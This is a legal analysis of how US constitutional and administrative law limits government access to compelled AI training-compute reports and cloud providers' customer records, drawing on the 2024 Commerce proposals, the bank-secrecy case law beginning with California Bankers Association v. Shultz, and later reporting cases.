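# Compelled compute reports and provider-held cloud records: how far US law limits government access

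## Two ways to inform the government about large training runs

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Engineers count it in operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication on a chip. During training, a model learns from data by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights. The largest training runs keep thousands of specialized chips busy for months, and only a few companies can afford them. Governments that want to know who is training the most powerful models have therefore used compute as a marker. Their rules set a threshold in operations, and a legal duty applies to any run that exceeds it. US officials have mostly used 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. People disagree about where to set the threshold because the amount of compute used to train a model is only a weak guide to what the model can do.

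The developer is the company or person training the model. Some developers own their machines, while others rent computing power from a provider, such as a cloud company. The government can question either the developer or the provider, and it can do so in two ways.

The first way is a threshold report, which the law requires someone to send to the government whenever a training run passes a set amount of compute. The second is to require cloud providers to keep files on all covered customers, called standing customer records, which the government sees only if it asks for them. American banks have had both kinds of duty since the 1970s, so much of the relevant case law is about banking.

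### A worked case

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips, and each performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, an assumed speed that allows for time spent waiting for data. Together the chips perform 8×10^18 operations a second, or about 6.9×10^23 a day, and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. The provider has 40,000 customers, and this developer is the only one whose run reaches that total.

A threshold report gives the government one document about one customer. A standing records requirement makes the provider keep 40,000 files, all but one about customers who never came near the threshold. The report may still be at least as intrusive, because it certainly reaches an official and describes the training run, while most of the files will probably stay on the provider's servers until the provider deletes them.

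### Recording, handing over and using

US law has different rules for making a record, giving it to the government, and using it afterwards. Suppose a rule requires a cloud provider to record and keep the times at which a developer logs in to rented machines. The rule imposes a cost on the provider and a risk on the developer, but officials learn the login times only when the provider gives the log to an agency. Most of the constitutional litigation concerns that step. If the agency later passes the log to prosecutors or an intelligence service, the developer must rely mainly on whatever statute or promise binds the agency.

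A company writes a threshold report in order to send it to the government, so creating the record and disclosing it are part of the same process. A cloud provider, by contrast, can keep customer records for years before handing them over. During that time, a judge can review a government demand for the records, or the provider can refuse it.

It also matters who reports the run, because a developer disclosing its own information can raise its own objections. A provider that discloses a customer's information may have little reason to resist, and the customer may not find out in time to contest the disclosure.

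### The January 2024 proposal for cloud providers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, included both designs in a rule it proposed on January 29, 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal applied to US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It concerned only those companies' foreign customers.

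Section 7.302 covered standing customer records. It would require each provider to run a written customer identification program, much like a bank's checks on new account holders. Before opening an account, the provider would have to find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners (individuals who have substantial control over the customer or own at least 25 percent of it) were US persons. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply. If not, the provider would have to collect an identity file with the customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and similar account facts. It would then have to verify the file and keep it for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the two-year period by saying that law enforcement might want the information if an account came under suspicion.

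Section 7.308 would require a provider to file a threshold report within 15 calendar days of a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, or of learning about such a transaction. Knowledge would include awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and officials could infer it from a provider's willful avoidance of the facts.

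| Information | Customer file (7.302) | Training report (7.308) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, including every business name in use | Yes | Yes |
| Address and, for an entity, the jurisdiction of its formation | Yes, with the places from which the customer will use the service | Yes, with the place from which an entity's training request comes |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Yes, up to the ultimate owner |
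| Means and source of payment, such as card, account or virtual currency wallet numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Email address and telephone number | Yes | Yes |
| IP addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence used to verify identity, and how the provider resolved discrepancies | Yes | No |
| Estimated number of operations in the run | No | Yes |
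| Expected start and completion dates | No | Yes |
| Training practices, including the main type of accelerator chip | No | Yes |
| Policies for protecting model weights, and security breaches in the past four years | No | Yes |

Neither list covers stored content, which is the training data, code and weights that the customer puts on the provider's machines. The row on IP addresses (the numbers that identify a connection to the internet) differs from the other identity fields. A name and a card number stay much the same for years, but a dated list of every access grows with the account and starts to resemble usage records, the provider's logs of which machines a customer used, when and for how long. The proposal tied the field to continuing checks on who controls the account, but the resulting log would also show when the customer used it.

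The report covers some things a provider would not ordinarily know. A cloud company can estimate operations from the chips it has rented out and the hours they ran, but it has no obvious way to learn about a customer's security breaches over four years except by asking. The provider also had to answer Commerce's follow-up requests within 15 days, and the text did not limit their subject. Requiring providers to send all this to an agency conflicts, at least on its face, with the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (SCA), which limits what providers may disclose to the government and by what legal process.

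Under the proposed rule, providers would keep their customer files rather than send them to Commerce in bulk. Each year they would certify their programs to Commerce, giving the number of their customers, a list of foreign resellers and a description of the tools they used to detect large training runs. They would give details of individual accounts only where they had failed to verify a foreign customer. The stated purpose of the records is "to facilitate law enforcement requests", but the proposal created no new procedure for those requests, so officers who wanted a file would have to use whatever legal process other law gave them.

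A provider with a good enough program for deterring abuse could get an exemption from the identification duties, but it would still have to file training reports.

The proposal did not specify an amount of compute. It left the technical conditions to later interpretive rules and said only that those conditions might include a quantity of compute used in pre-training. It also did not separate providers from developers as neatly as the two designs suggest. In two of its four examples, a US company trains the model for a foreign client, so the same company does the training and files the report.

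The worked case fits this proposal only if all 40,000 customers are foreign. If they are, the files would cost roughly $1.56 million, based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of about $39 in staff time to identify and check each new account. The bureau assumed only 100 to 1,000 new covered accounts per provider each year. The training report would probably be due before day 145. In the proposal's first example, the duty to report arises once a foreign company has signed an agreement to train a qualifying model, so the provider might have to report before training starts.

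### Developer reports under the Defense Production Act

Eight months later, Commerce proposed a second rule, aimed at developers, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," on whether US industry can support the national defense. The act covers both reports and the keeping of records, so in principle it could support either design, and Commerce chose reports.

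The duty fell on US persons, including companies organized under US law and any individual located in the country. A training run of more than 10^26 operations would trigger it, and so would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with very fast internal networking and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. The 20,000 chips in the worked case would meet the cluster threshold only if each had a peak of more than 5×10^15 operations a second, over twelve times its assumed useful speed. The training run would trigger the duty either way.

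A covered developer would first send a short notice by email, on a quarterly schedule, listing what it had planned for the next six months. Suppose the run in the worked case starts on May 1 and ends around September 23. The notice due on April 15 covers plans up to October 15, so the government would hear of the run about two weeks before it began. Commerce would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

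- training activities, and the physical and digital security around them
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws
- other information bearing on safety, reliability or national security

Under the proposal, the questions "may not be limited to" these topics. Developers would have to provide any clarifications within seven days. A developer with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The government would treat the answers as confidential under the act.

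Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds, compared with an estimated 25 to 1,837 businesses affected by the cloud proposal. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year.

Commerce justified using a defense production statute by arguing that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so officials needed to know whether the models would be available, reliable and secure. The argument seems strongest for questions about who has the machines and what they are building. Industrial capacity is less directly connected to test results on biological weapons, and Commerce linked the two in its proposal by saying that the defense industry must prepare for hostile use of such models.

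Commerce has compelled reporting at least once. According to the Federal Register notice, it sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The proposed rule would have made this reporting an ongoing requirement.

Together, the two proposals would have divided developers largely by nationality. A US company training on rented machines would have to file its own report, and its provider would not have to report it. If a foreign company trained from abroad on the same machines, the provider would have to report it, and the company would have no duty under the September proposal.

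### Where the rules stand in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's main order on AI, on January 20, 2025. This ended Commerce's instructions to write the September proposal and two parts of the cloud proposal, the training report and the rules for foreign resellers. Commerce is still under instruction to write the cloud proposal's record-keeping half, the customer identification program, because that came from Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which the president did not revoke. Commerce could probably also propose developer reports again without a new order, because the Defense Production Act is still law and Commerce drew its delegated power under the act from a 2012 order.

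Commerce does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn either proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the cloud rule as proposed in a March 2025 copy of its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, two months after the revocation. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the government's list of rules awaiting White House review, showed neither proposal among the rules received between late July and early December 2026. Both are best read as drafts that no company has to obey and no court has had reason to rule on.

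Commerce has also regulated rented compute through export licensing. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows that a data center will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the rated power of chips. Twenty thousand current training chips exceed that limit many times over. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.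 The license requirement depends on the capacity supplied to a class of customers, so a single training run does not trigger it, however large. The rule still pushes data center operators to find out who their customers' parent companies are, and Morrison Foerster advises them to review their customer checks.

States require more of developers than the federal government does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws that take effect at the start of 2027 require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California defines frontier models using a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only an incident triggers these reports, so a developer need not report a training run merely for exceeding the threshold.

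### The legal terms

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A search is a government act that intrudes on something the amendment protects, such as an officer opening a desk drawer or, in some circumstances, an agency obtaining records from a company's computers. The main test is whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that they expected privacy in the thing and society accepts that expectation. If a demand for records does not intrude on anything protected, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict it, although a statute still may.

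If the demand is a search, it must be reasonable. In criminal investigations that usually means a warrant, which is a judge's advance permission to search a particular place for particular things. The judge may grant one only on probable cause, meaning facts that make it fairly likely that the search will find evidence of a crime. In the worked case, an investigator who believed that the developer had trained its model on stolen code might be able to show probable cause for the rented machines. Nobody could show it for all 40,000 customer files, because nearly all of those customers have done nothing to raise suspicion. If every file required a warrant, a system of standing records would still help the government investigate a known suspect, but it would be of little use for finding out who is training large models.

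A subpoena is an order to produce records. The records usually need only be relevant to an inquiry, and many agencies can issue a subpoena without first going to a judge. The company that receives it gathers the records and can ordinarily ask a court to narrow or cancel the order before handing anything over. A threshold report differs from both a warrant and a subpoena because no official chooses who must report. The regulation sets the requirement in advance for everyone above the threshold, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing.

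Companies can challenge such a regulation in two ways. In a facial challenge, the company asks a court to strike down the rule as written, often before anyone has enforced it, and generally has to show that the rule is unlawful in all or nearly all of its applications. In an as-applied challenge, the company objects only to what the rule does in its own case. If the provider with 40,000 customers sued to strike down a reporting rule on the day it took effect, it would be bringing a facial challenge. If it filed the basic report but refused a follow-up request for the developer's source code, it could defend its refusal with an as-applied challenge. A rule that survives a facial challenge can still fail an as-applied one, so the kind of challenge a court was deciding affects how much its ruling settles.

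## Testing a compelled report under California Bankers Association v. Shultz

A lawyer defending a compute report would probably start with *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the US Supreme Court upheld the Treasury's record-keeping and reporting rules for banks. The plaintiffs sued in June 1972, a few weeks before the rules took effect, so the Court had little evidence about whom the reports would affect. Partly for that reason, it left one important question unanswered.

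### What banks and their customers had to do

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 after hearings on two problems. Some of the larger banks had cut back on photographing checks, so investigators could no longer count on finding copies. Americans were also using secret foreign accounts to evade taxes and hide the proceeds of crime. The Act authorized the Treasury to require records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings." Banks faced penalties only for violating Treasury regulations, so the burden depended on what the Treasury chose to require.

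Under the regulations, banks had to record the identity and taxpayer number of each new account holder and copy most checks drawn on them for more than $100. They had to keep most of these records for five years. Officials still needed a summons, a subpoena or some other process under existing law to see the records.

Two duties concerning money abroad fell mainly on customers. Anyone who took more than $5,000 in cash or similar instruments across the border, or received it from abroad, generally had to file a report. People in the United States who had foreign bank accounts had to disclose them on their tax returns.

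Banks also had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Internal Revenue Service. A bank gave the name, address, occupation and social security number of the person at the counter, similar details about anyone that person was acting for, the amount and type of currency, and the identification shown. It could leave out established customers whose large cash dealings were normal for their line of business. In the oral argument transcript for the US Supreme Court's *California Bankers Association v. George P. Shultz* (1974), one justice gave the example of a machine shop with a weekly payroll of $15,000. The government's lawyer, Lawrence Wallace, told the justices that banks had filed similar reports since 1945, and that those reports had led to 129 fraud cases in 1957 and 1958 alone.

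### The lawsuit and the district court's ruling

The plaintiffs were several bank customers, a bank called Security National, an association of 158 California banks, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which feared that copies of checks would reveal its donors. They argued mainly that the Act violated the Fourth Amendment. A three-judge US District Court in California upheld everything except the domestic cash report, which it blocked with one judge dissenting.

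The district judges accepted that bank customers had no right to stop a subpoena for the bank's own records of their accounts. But in the cases behind this rule, an agency had asked only for the bank's own records, followed an established procedure, and claimed that the records were relevant to a specific inquiry. The judges found none of these features in the domestic reporting provisions. The Treasury could demand reports routinely, and neither the bank nor the customer could test beforehand whether a demand was reasonable.

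The judges also worried about how much reporting the Treasury could require. It had asked only about cash above $10,000, but the Act would have let it demand a report on a check of any size and further details from the customer. They called this "virtually unlimited reporting" and held that it went well beyond constitutional limits.

| Duty | Who had to act | District court | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
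| Keep customers' identities and copies of checks | Banks | Upheld | Upheld |
| Report more than $5,000 crossing the border | Generally, whoever moved or received the money | Upheld | Upheld |
| Disclose foreign accounts | Account holders | Upheld | Upheld |
| Report domestic cash transactions above $10,000 | Banks | Blocked | Upheld against the banks; customers' claim undecided |

### The Supreme Court on records

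Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of the nine justices, rejected the banks' complaint that the Act turned them into government agents who watched their customers. He wrote that banks were not "conscripted neutrals," because a bank is a party to every check drawn on it and benefits from the public's willingness to use checks. He also did not consider the cost a problem. Bank of America had spent $392,000 on the required microfilming in 1971, compared with a net income of more than $178 million.

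The customers argued that a bank compelled to copy their checks was seizing their papers for the government. The Court rejected this because the regulations did not require the bank to disclose the copies, and officials would still need legal process to get them. The "mere maintenance of the records" therefore violated no depositor's Fourth Amendment rights. Rehnquist added that many banks had kept such records voluntarily, which suggested the records were useful to the banks themselves.

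### The Supreme Court on foreign and domestic reports

In considering the border reports, the Court first reasoned that a compelled report does not violate the Fourth Amendment merely because it is compelled, since the government had relied for sixty years on people reporting their own incomes for tax. The plaintiffs compared the rules to a general warrant, which lets officers rummage through papers without saying what they are looking for. The justices disagreed because the rules covered a limited group of large transactions that offered the most opportunity for evading the law. They gave particular weight to the money crossing a national border, where travelers already had to identify themselves and let officials inspect their belongings.

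On this point, the Court did rule on customers' own Fourth Amendment rights. One plaintiff had repeatedly sent more than $5,000 abroad, and he and three others had foreign accounts, so the rules plainly applied to them.

For the domestic report, Rehnquist said the district court should have considered what the Treasury did require, rather than what it might require under the Act. He then applied a test from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case about reports that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded from a company. Under that test, an agency may compel a business to report if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. *Morton Salt* also established that corporations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals do.

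The banks' lawyer, John Anderson, told the justices that banks would never need the reported details for their own purposes. Rehnquist partly agreed. He thought a bank probably would not collect so much detail on its own, and to that extent the rule made the bank question its customer for the government's benefit. He still upheld the rule because the bank was a party to the transaction and earned income from it, much of the information would reach it in the ordinary course of business, and the extra details were limited, clearly described and related to Congress's finding that criminals misused large cash transactions.

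### The claim the Court never decided

The Court rejected the banks' own claims on this reasoning, but a customer might have a separate objection to a bank's report about them. To raise it in federal court, the customer needs standing, which requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen. None of the depositors had alleged a cash transaction above $10,000, so the Court held that they lacked standing to challenge the domestic report. It also refused to let the banks raise the customers' claims for them. Having a bank account was enough for standing to challenge the record-keeping rules, because those rules affected every depositor to some degree.

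In a footnote, the Court said it was not implying that a customer with standing would win. Two years later, it held in *United States v. Miller* that depositors had no protected expectation of privacy in their banks' records, which made such a claim much harder to win.

The Court also did not decide whether customers had a right to know about the reports. A House committee had wanted customers to join in the reports, partly so that banks could not secretly inform on them. A Senate committee had read the same statutory language as letting the Treasury choose who reported. The Treasury required only the bank to report and did not require it to notify the customer. The Court said this did not violate the banks' constitutional rights.

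### Powell's warning and the three dissents

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the result because the Treasury had limited domestic reports to cash transactions above $10,000. He wrote that "a significant extension" of the reporting requirements "would pose substantial and difficult constitutional questions for me." Financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and under the Act this information would reach officials without a judge reviewing the demand. Powell and Blackmun joined Rehnquist's opinion in full, so their concurrence did not change the holding. But the opinion would have had only four votes without them, which suggests that a much broader reporting rule might have lost.

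Justice William Douglas would have held that customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records. "In a sense, a person is defined by the checks he writes," he argued, because an investigator could use them to identify the person's doctors, lawyers, creditors and political allies. He compared the Act to a law requiring telephone companies to record every call and give the recordings to any federal agency that asked.

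Justice William Brennan objected mainly to how much power Congress had given the Treasury. The Act carried criminal penalties and affected fundamental rights, yet Congress had let an official decide which reports and records to demand, with almost no guidance except that they be useful to investigators.

Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the compelled copying was itself a search and seizure. He considered the majority's separation of keeping a record from disclosing it unrealistic, because banks often let investigators see records without a summons. He predicted that courts would call customers' claims "premature until such time as they can be deemed too late," and *Miller* largely confirmed this prediction.

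Marshall's objection applies more directly to standing customer records than to threshold reports. Under his view, a rule requiring a cloud provider to keep 40,000 files solely for the government's use would raise a Fourth Amendment question as soon as the provider made the first file, whereas under the majority's approach the question arises only when an official asks for a file.

### If the developer reports its own run

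If the law requires the developer in the worked case to report its training run, the developer is in a weaker position than the banks in *Shultz*. A bank could say that the cash belonged to someone else's business, but the developer plans and carries out the run itself. It already knows the start date, expected end date and approximate number of operations, much as a taxpayer knows their own income. A short report of those facts and the company's name would very likely be reasonable.

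Commerce would have more difficulty with the *Morton Salt* requirement that an inquiry be within the agency's authority. Congress wrote the statute behind the bank reports specifically to require financial records and reports, after extensive hearings on how criminals used banks. Commerce based its proposal for developers on the much more general Defense Production Act. If a court found that that Act did not authorize questions about, say, biological weapons tests, it would not need to decide the Fourth Amendment question. A new statute with its own findings about large training runs would put the government in a position much closer to the Treasury's in *Shultz*.

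A threshold of 10^26 operations is about as definite as one of $10,000, at least for a developer that counts its own operations. Commerce's open-ended follow-up questions would have been much less definite. When the *Shultz* lawsuit began, a Treasury regulation similarly allowed the secretary to impose additional reporting duties by written order. The Treasury removed this power in January 1973, but the justices said the plaintiffs' argument against it would have failed anyway because the Treasury had never used it to demand the banks' records.

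By the same reasoning, a facial challenge based on what officials might someday ask would probably fail. The developer would do better to bring an as-applied challenge to a particular question.

*Morton Salt* gives less support for compelling a report from an individual, because it relies partly on the special position of corporations. An individual would have a stronger privacy argument, although the tax return analogy would still weaken it. Few individuals could afford 20,000 chips for five months, so this difference has little practical effect at a threshold of 10^26.

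### If the provider keeps files and reports the run

The *Shultz* ruling on bank records applies closely to the provider's 40,000 customer files. Keeping the files is not a search under *Shultz* if the government can see them only through a subpoena or other existing legal process. Cost would probably not defeat the recordkeeping requirement either. The files would cost an estimated $1.56 million. For a provider with an annual net income of about $700 million, that is roughly the same share of income that Bank of America spent.

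In discussing the banks' costs, Rehnquist also noted that the banks had federal deposit insurance, so Congress could treat record-keeping as a condition of public support. He left open what questions would arise if Congress had relied only on its power over interstate commerce. Cloud providers have no comparable insurance, but the difference may not matter much, because elsewhere in the opinion he described the commerce power in very broad terms and cited cases in which the Court had upheld record-keeping requirements for ordinary employers and businesses.

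Inspections could make the requirement to keep these files harder to defend. The Treasury's regulations allowed officials to inspect bank records to check compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed similar checks on cloud providers, including compliance assessments and audits of their identification programs. If auditors checked a sample of files on the provider's premises, this would resemble the arrangement for banks. If they copied all 40,000 files and gave them to investigators, the government could no longer say that access depended on ordinary legal process.

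A report about the training run raises the issue that *Shultz* left open. The depositors lacked standing because nothing showed that a bank would report them. A developer that has signed a contract for 20,000 chips and announced a run above 10^26 operations can show that the provider will have to report it, which the other 39,999 customers cannot do. If the developer sued at that point, it would be bringing the customer's claim that the *Shultz* depositors could not, but it would then have to address *Miller*.

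The developer might not know about the report in time to sue. Wallace told the justices that customers would probably learn of a bank's report when the bank asked them for the necessary information. This argument works fairly well for a detailed compute report, which a provider could not complete without questioning its customer. But a provider could report only the customer's name and the number of rented chips without asking the customer anything. A short report is easier for the government to defend as limited, but the customer may be less likely to learn of it.

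The proposed report covered only foreign customers, so the government could also cite the ruling on border reports. A foreign company renting machines in the United States is engaged in foreign commerce, which Congress has broad power to regulate. The comparison with inspecting travelers is looser, because a customer who logs in to a rented machine carries nothing through customs. Downloading the finished weights abroad would be the closest equivalent to carrying cash out of the country, but the training transaction triggered the proposed reporting duty, whether or not the weights left.

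### Is a cloud provider like a bank taking a cash deposit?

Proposals for identity checks on cloud customers often borrow from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends learning from the financial sector's experience, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such checks as "a natural extension" of their success in finance. The analogy may be right as policy, but as a legal argument for compelled reports, it is good for machine rentals and weaker for what customers do with the machines.

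A provider is a party to the rental. It signs the contract, earns the income and must know how many chips it supplied, and for how long, to bill the customer. According to comments that the Bureau of Industry and Security received, providers don't all collect the same customer data, but they normally collect an email address and a means of payment. A report of the customer's identity, the number of chips and the rental dates would therefore contain mostly information the provider already had, as the cash report did for banks.

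The customer controls the training run it carries out on the provider's computers. When a customer deposits $15,000 in cash, the bank takes part in the whole transaction, but it does not have to report how the customer earned the money or plans to spend it. A provider that had to describe its customer's training methods would be reporting on an activity to which it was not a party in the way a bank is party to a deposit. Under *Shultz*, the government may require a bank to ask for some information it does not already have, but the Court approved this for a few identifying details about a transaction the bank itself handled.

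The number of operations is also harder for a provider to establish than an amount of cash. In the worked case, the bill would show about 70 million chip-hours, which comes to 10^26 operations only at the assumed useful speed. If the developer's software used the chips half as efficiently, the bill would be the same but the total would be 5×10^25, below the threshold. The developer might also have trained two smaller models, or used some of the chips to answer users' questions. If it had divided the work equally between two providers, neither would have supplied enough compute to reach the threshold. To find out, a provider would have to ask the developer or look more closely at what the machines were doing.

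Timing makes the provider's task even harder. Banks report deposits after they happen, but the January 2024 proposal also covered transactions that might lead to a qualifying run. A provider might therefore have had to predict what a customer would do with the chips over the next five months.

Compute reports compare better with cash reports on selectivity and privacy. Anderson thought that a large commercial bank might handle hundreds of cash transactions above $10,000 every day, while only one of the provider's 40,000 customers in the worked case is above the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) similarly argues that a focus on frontier AI affects only a small number of firms and providers. Officials can also learn much less about anyone's beliefs or private life from an operation count than from a collection of personal checks. The count may reveal a company's commercial plans,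 but Powell was concerned about the "intimate areas of an individual's personal affairs."

The bank-reporting exemption for customers who normally deal in large amounts of cash would work poorly in a compute rule. A leading AI company might train models above 10^26 operations several times a year, so the exemption would excuse the developer that officials most wanted reports on. A compute rule would have to define an unusual transaction by comparison with other customers, and it would lose one of the limits the Treasury had placed on its reporting requirement.

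The government's interest in cash also rested on experience. In *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975), the US Supreme Court cited *Shultz* in explaining why tax officials had a legitimate interest in "large or unusual financial transactions, especially those involving cash." Tax investigators had used reports of such transactions for decades. The case for compute reports depends more on predictions about what a large model might be able to do. A court would probably defer to Congress on those predictions, but it might want a clearer explanation from an agency acting without specific instructions from Congress.

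The executive order behind the January 2024 proposal required reports to include at least the foreign customer's identity and the existence of a qualifying training run. A report limited to those facts would be fairly close to the cash report, except that it is difficult to know when a run qualifies. Commerce's fuller list included training practices and protections for model weights, which would need their own justification.

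*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a system that would go much further. It would include monitoring and reporting systems, and providers would log all access and usage patterns under each user's identity. Under *Shultz*, providers could probably keep those logs for the government to request later. If they had to send the logs of all 40,000 customers to an agency automatically, they would be reporting far more than one abnormally large transaction, and a court would have good reason to treat the rule as the kind of extension Powell had in mind.

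## Setting the threshold and the contents of a report

Despite Powell's warning, Congress and federal agencies have several times gone further than the cash reports upheld in *Shultz*. They have required companies to name their owners, shops near the Mexican border to report cash payments of a few hundred dollars, and brokers to report every stock trade. The resulting lawsuits suggest what the government could require in a compute report and how low it could set the threshold. Recent reporting rules have had more trouble under administrative law, which governs how agencies make and justify their rules, than under the Fourth Amendment.

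### Naming a company's owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to find out who was behind anonymous shell companies. The Act sets no minimum dollar amount for reporting. Corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities have to report unless an exemption applies, and Congress found that people form more than two million corporations and limited liability companies a year. A compute threshold limits reporting to large users of compute, but the Act's duty falls mostly on small businesses because the Act exempts banks, insurers, nonprofits and any firm with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in annual sales.

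A company files a short form giving the Treasury the name, date of birth, address and government identification of each beneficial owner and of whoever filed the papers to create it. The company must update the report within 30 days of a change.

A business association and a property manager challenged the Act on its face, arguing in part that it allowed searches without suspicion for general law enforcement. A district court instead struck the Act down because it found that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed that decision on December 16, 2025, and also rejected the Fourth Amendment claim. Judge Brasher (2025), in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, relied on *Shultz*. He reasoned that the duty was the same for every company that met the definition,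 with "nothing arbitrary or discretionary about its application," and that the report was no more detailed than the ones banks had filed about their customers. He also cited the Act's privacy rules, which restrict which agencies can get the information and require audits of how the Treasury uses it.

The ruling is good evidence that a short report does not become an unreasonable search merely because millions of companies must file it. It is a weaker guide to how a court would treat a particular company's challenge. Both sides had agreed to resolve this facial challenge without discovery, so the judges had little evidence about any company for which the report would be unusually revealing.

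The Treasury had by then narrowed the duty by exempting domestic companies in March 2025. It expected reports from only about 12,000 foreign entities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reported. That left the Eleventh Circuit's decision in place but did not endorse it. Texas Top Cop Shop (2026), another of the Act's challengers, described a split between that decision and a Texas district court's in a petition to the justices, but the split concerned Congress's commerce power.

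A developer's report on its own training run would be similar in form, because the company would be describing itself in a few fixed fields. Commerce's 2024 proposal would first have required a short notice of this kind from every developer above the threshold. The open-ended follow-up questions would be harder to defend using Brasher's reasoning, because officials could ask one developer for far more than another.

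### Reporting cash payments above $200

The Treasury's orders for the southwest border changed the reporting threshold much more than the report form. In March 2025 its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) told money services businesses, which cash checks, change currency and wire money, to report cash transactions of more than $200, rather than the usual $10,000. The order applied in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas, home to over one million people. Businesses had to report the same customer details as in *Shultz*. Those that sued in Texas also had to report details such as email addresses, telephone numbers and the bank accounts that sent or received the money.

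One of those businesses expected its reports to rise from 10 a month to 3,288. At FinCEN's estimate of about 24 minutes a report, that would take roughly 1,300 hours a month. In San Diego, a shop called Novedades y Servicios had never handled a cash transaction above $10,000, and its owner estimated that the order covered at least 99 percent of its business. She reported that in the one week the new requirements applied to her, she lost 50 to 60 percent of the customers she explained them to.

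On May 19, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), stopped FinCEN from enforcing the order against the businesses that had sued. It found that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment. The government argued that *Shultz* had settled the matter, but the court replied that the rule in *Shultz* applied uniformly nationwide and covered only abnormally large transactions, whereas this order singled out certain businesses and covered most of their transactions. The court considered the paperwork another reason the order was unreasonable. It also declined, at that early stage, to assume that customers had no privacy interest in the reports.

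This is probably the most useful Fourth Amendment ruling for someone challenging a low compute threshold, but it was only a preliminary view of who was likely to win. The court also relied on the low amount, the selective coverage and the burden together, so it is unclear whether any one of them would have been enough. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* covers a similar suit in which a second Texas court adopted the first court's reasoning in October 2025.

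The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld a separate injunction on July 13, 2026 without deciding the Fourth Amendment claim. The statute behind the border reports lets the Treasury set special thresholds by "order." In administrative law, an order usually settles a matter between particular parties, while a rule sets policy for a whole class. Judge Koh (2026), in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN*, concluded that the border order was probably a rule, because it applied to every money services business in the area and FinCEN had made no findings about any of them. FinCEN therefore probably lacked the power to issue it as an order, and should have asked for public comment first. It had also failed to consider what compliance would cost. The government's only evidence to the contrary was an undated draft memo with edits still marked and no sign that FinCEN's director had approved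 it. The third judge dissented only because he thought the shop had not proved irreparable harm.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas injunction on December 7, 2026. According to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that FinCEN seemed to have "plucked the number out of thin air." FinCEN's internal memo listed two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, neither on the border. Raw Story describes only administrative-law problems, so the Texas court's Fourth Amendment ruling may still have no support from an appeals court.

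FinCEN had already raised the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025, in a new order that also covered parts of Arizona. It added parts of New Mexico in March 2026. In September 2026 it renewed the order for New Mexico and Texas only, according to the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), a press release from the shop's lawyers. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the $1,000 threshold. In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to lower the threshold for collecting customers' details on cross-border payments, as Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported.

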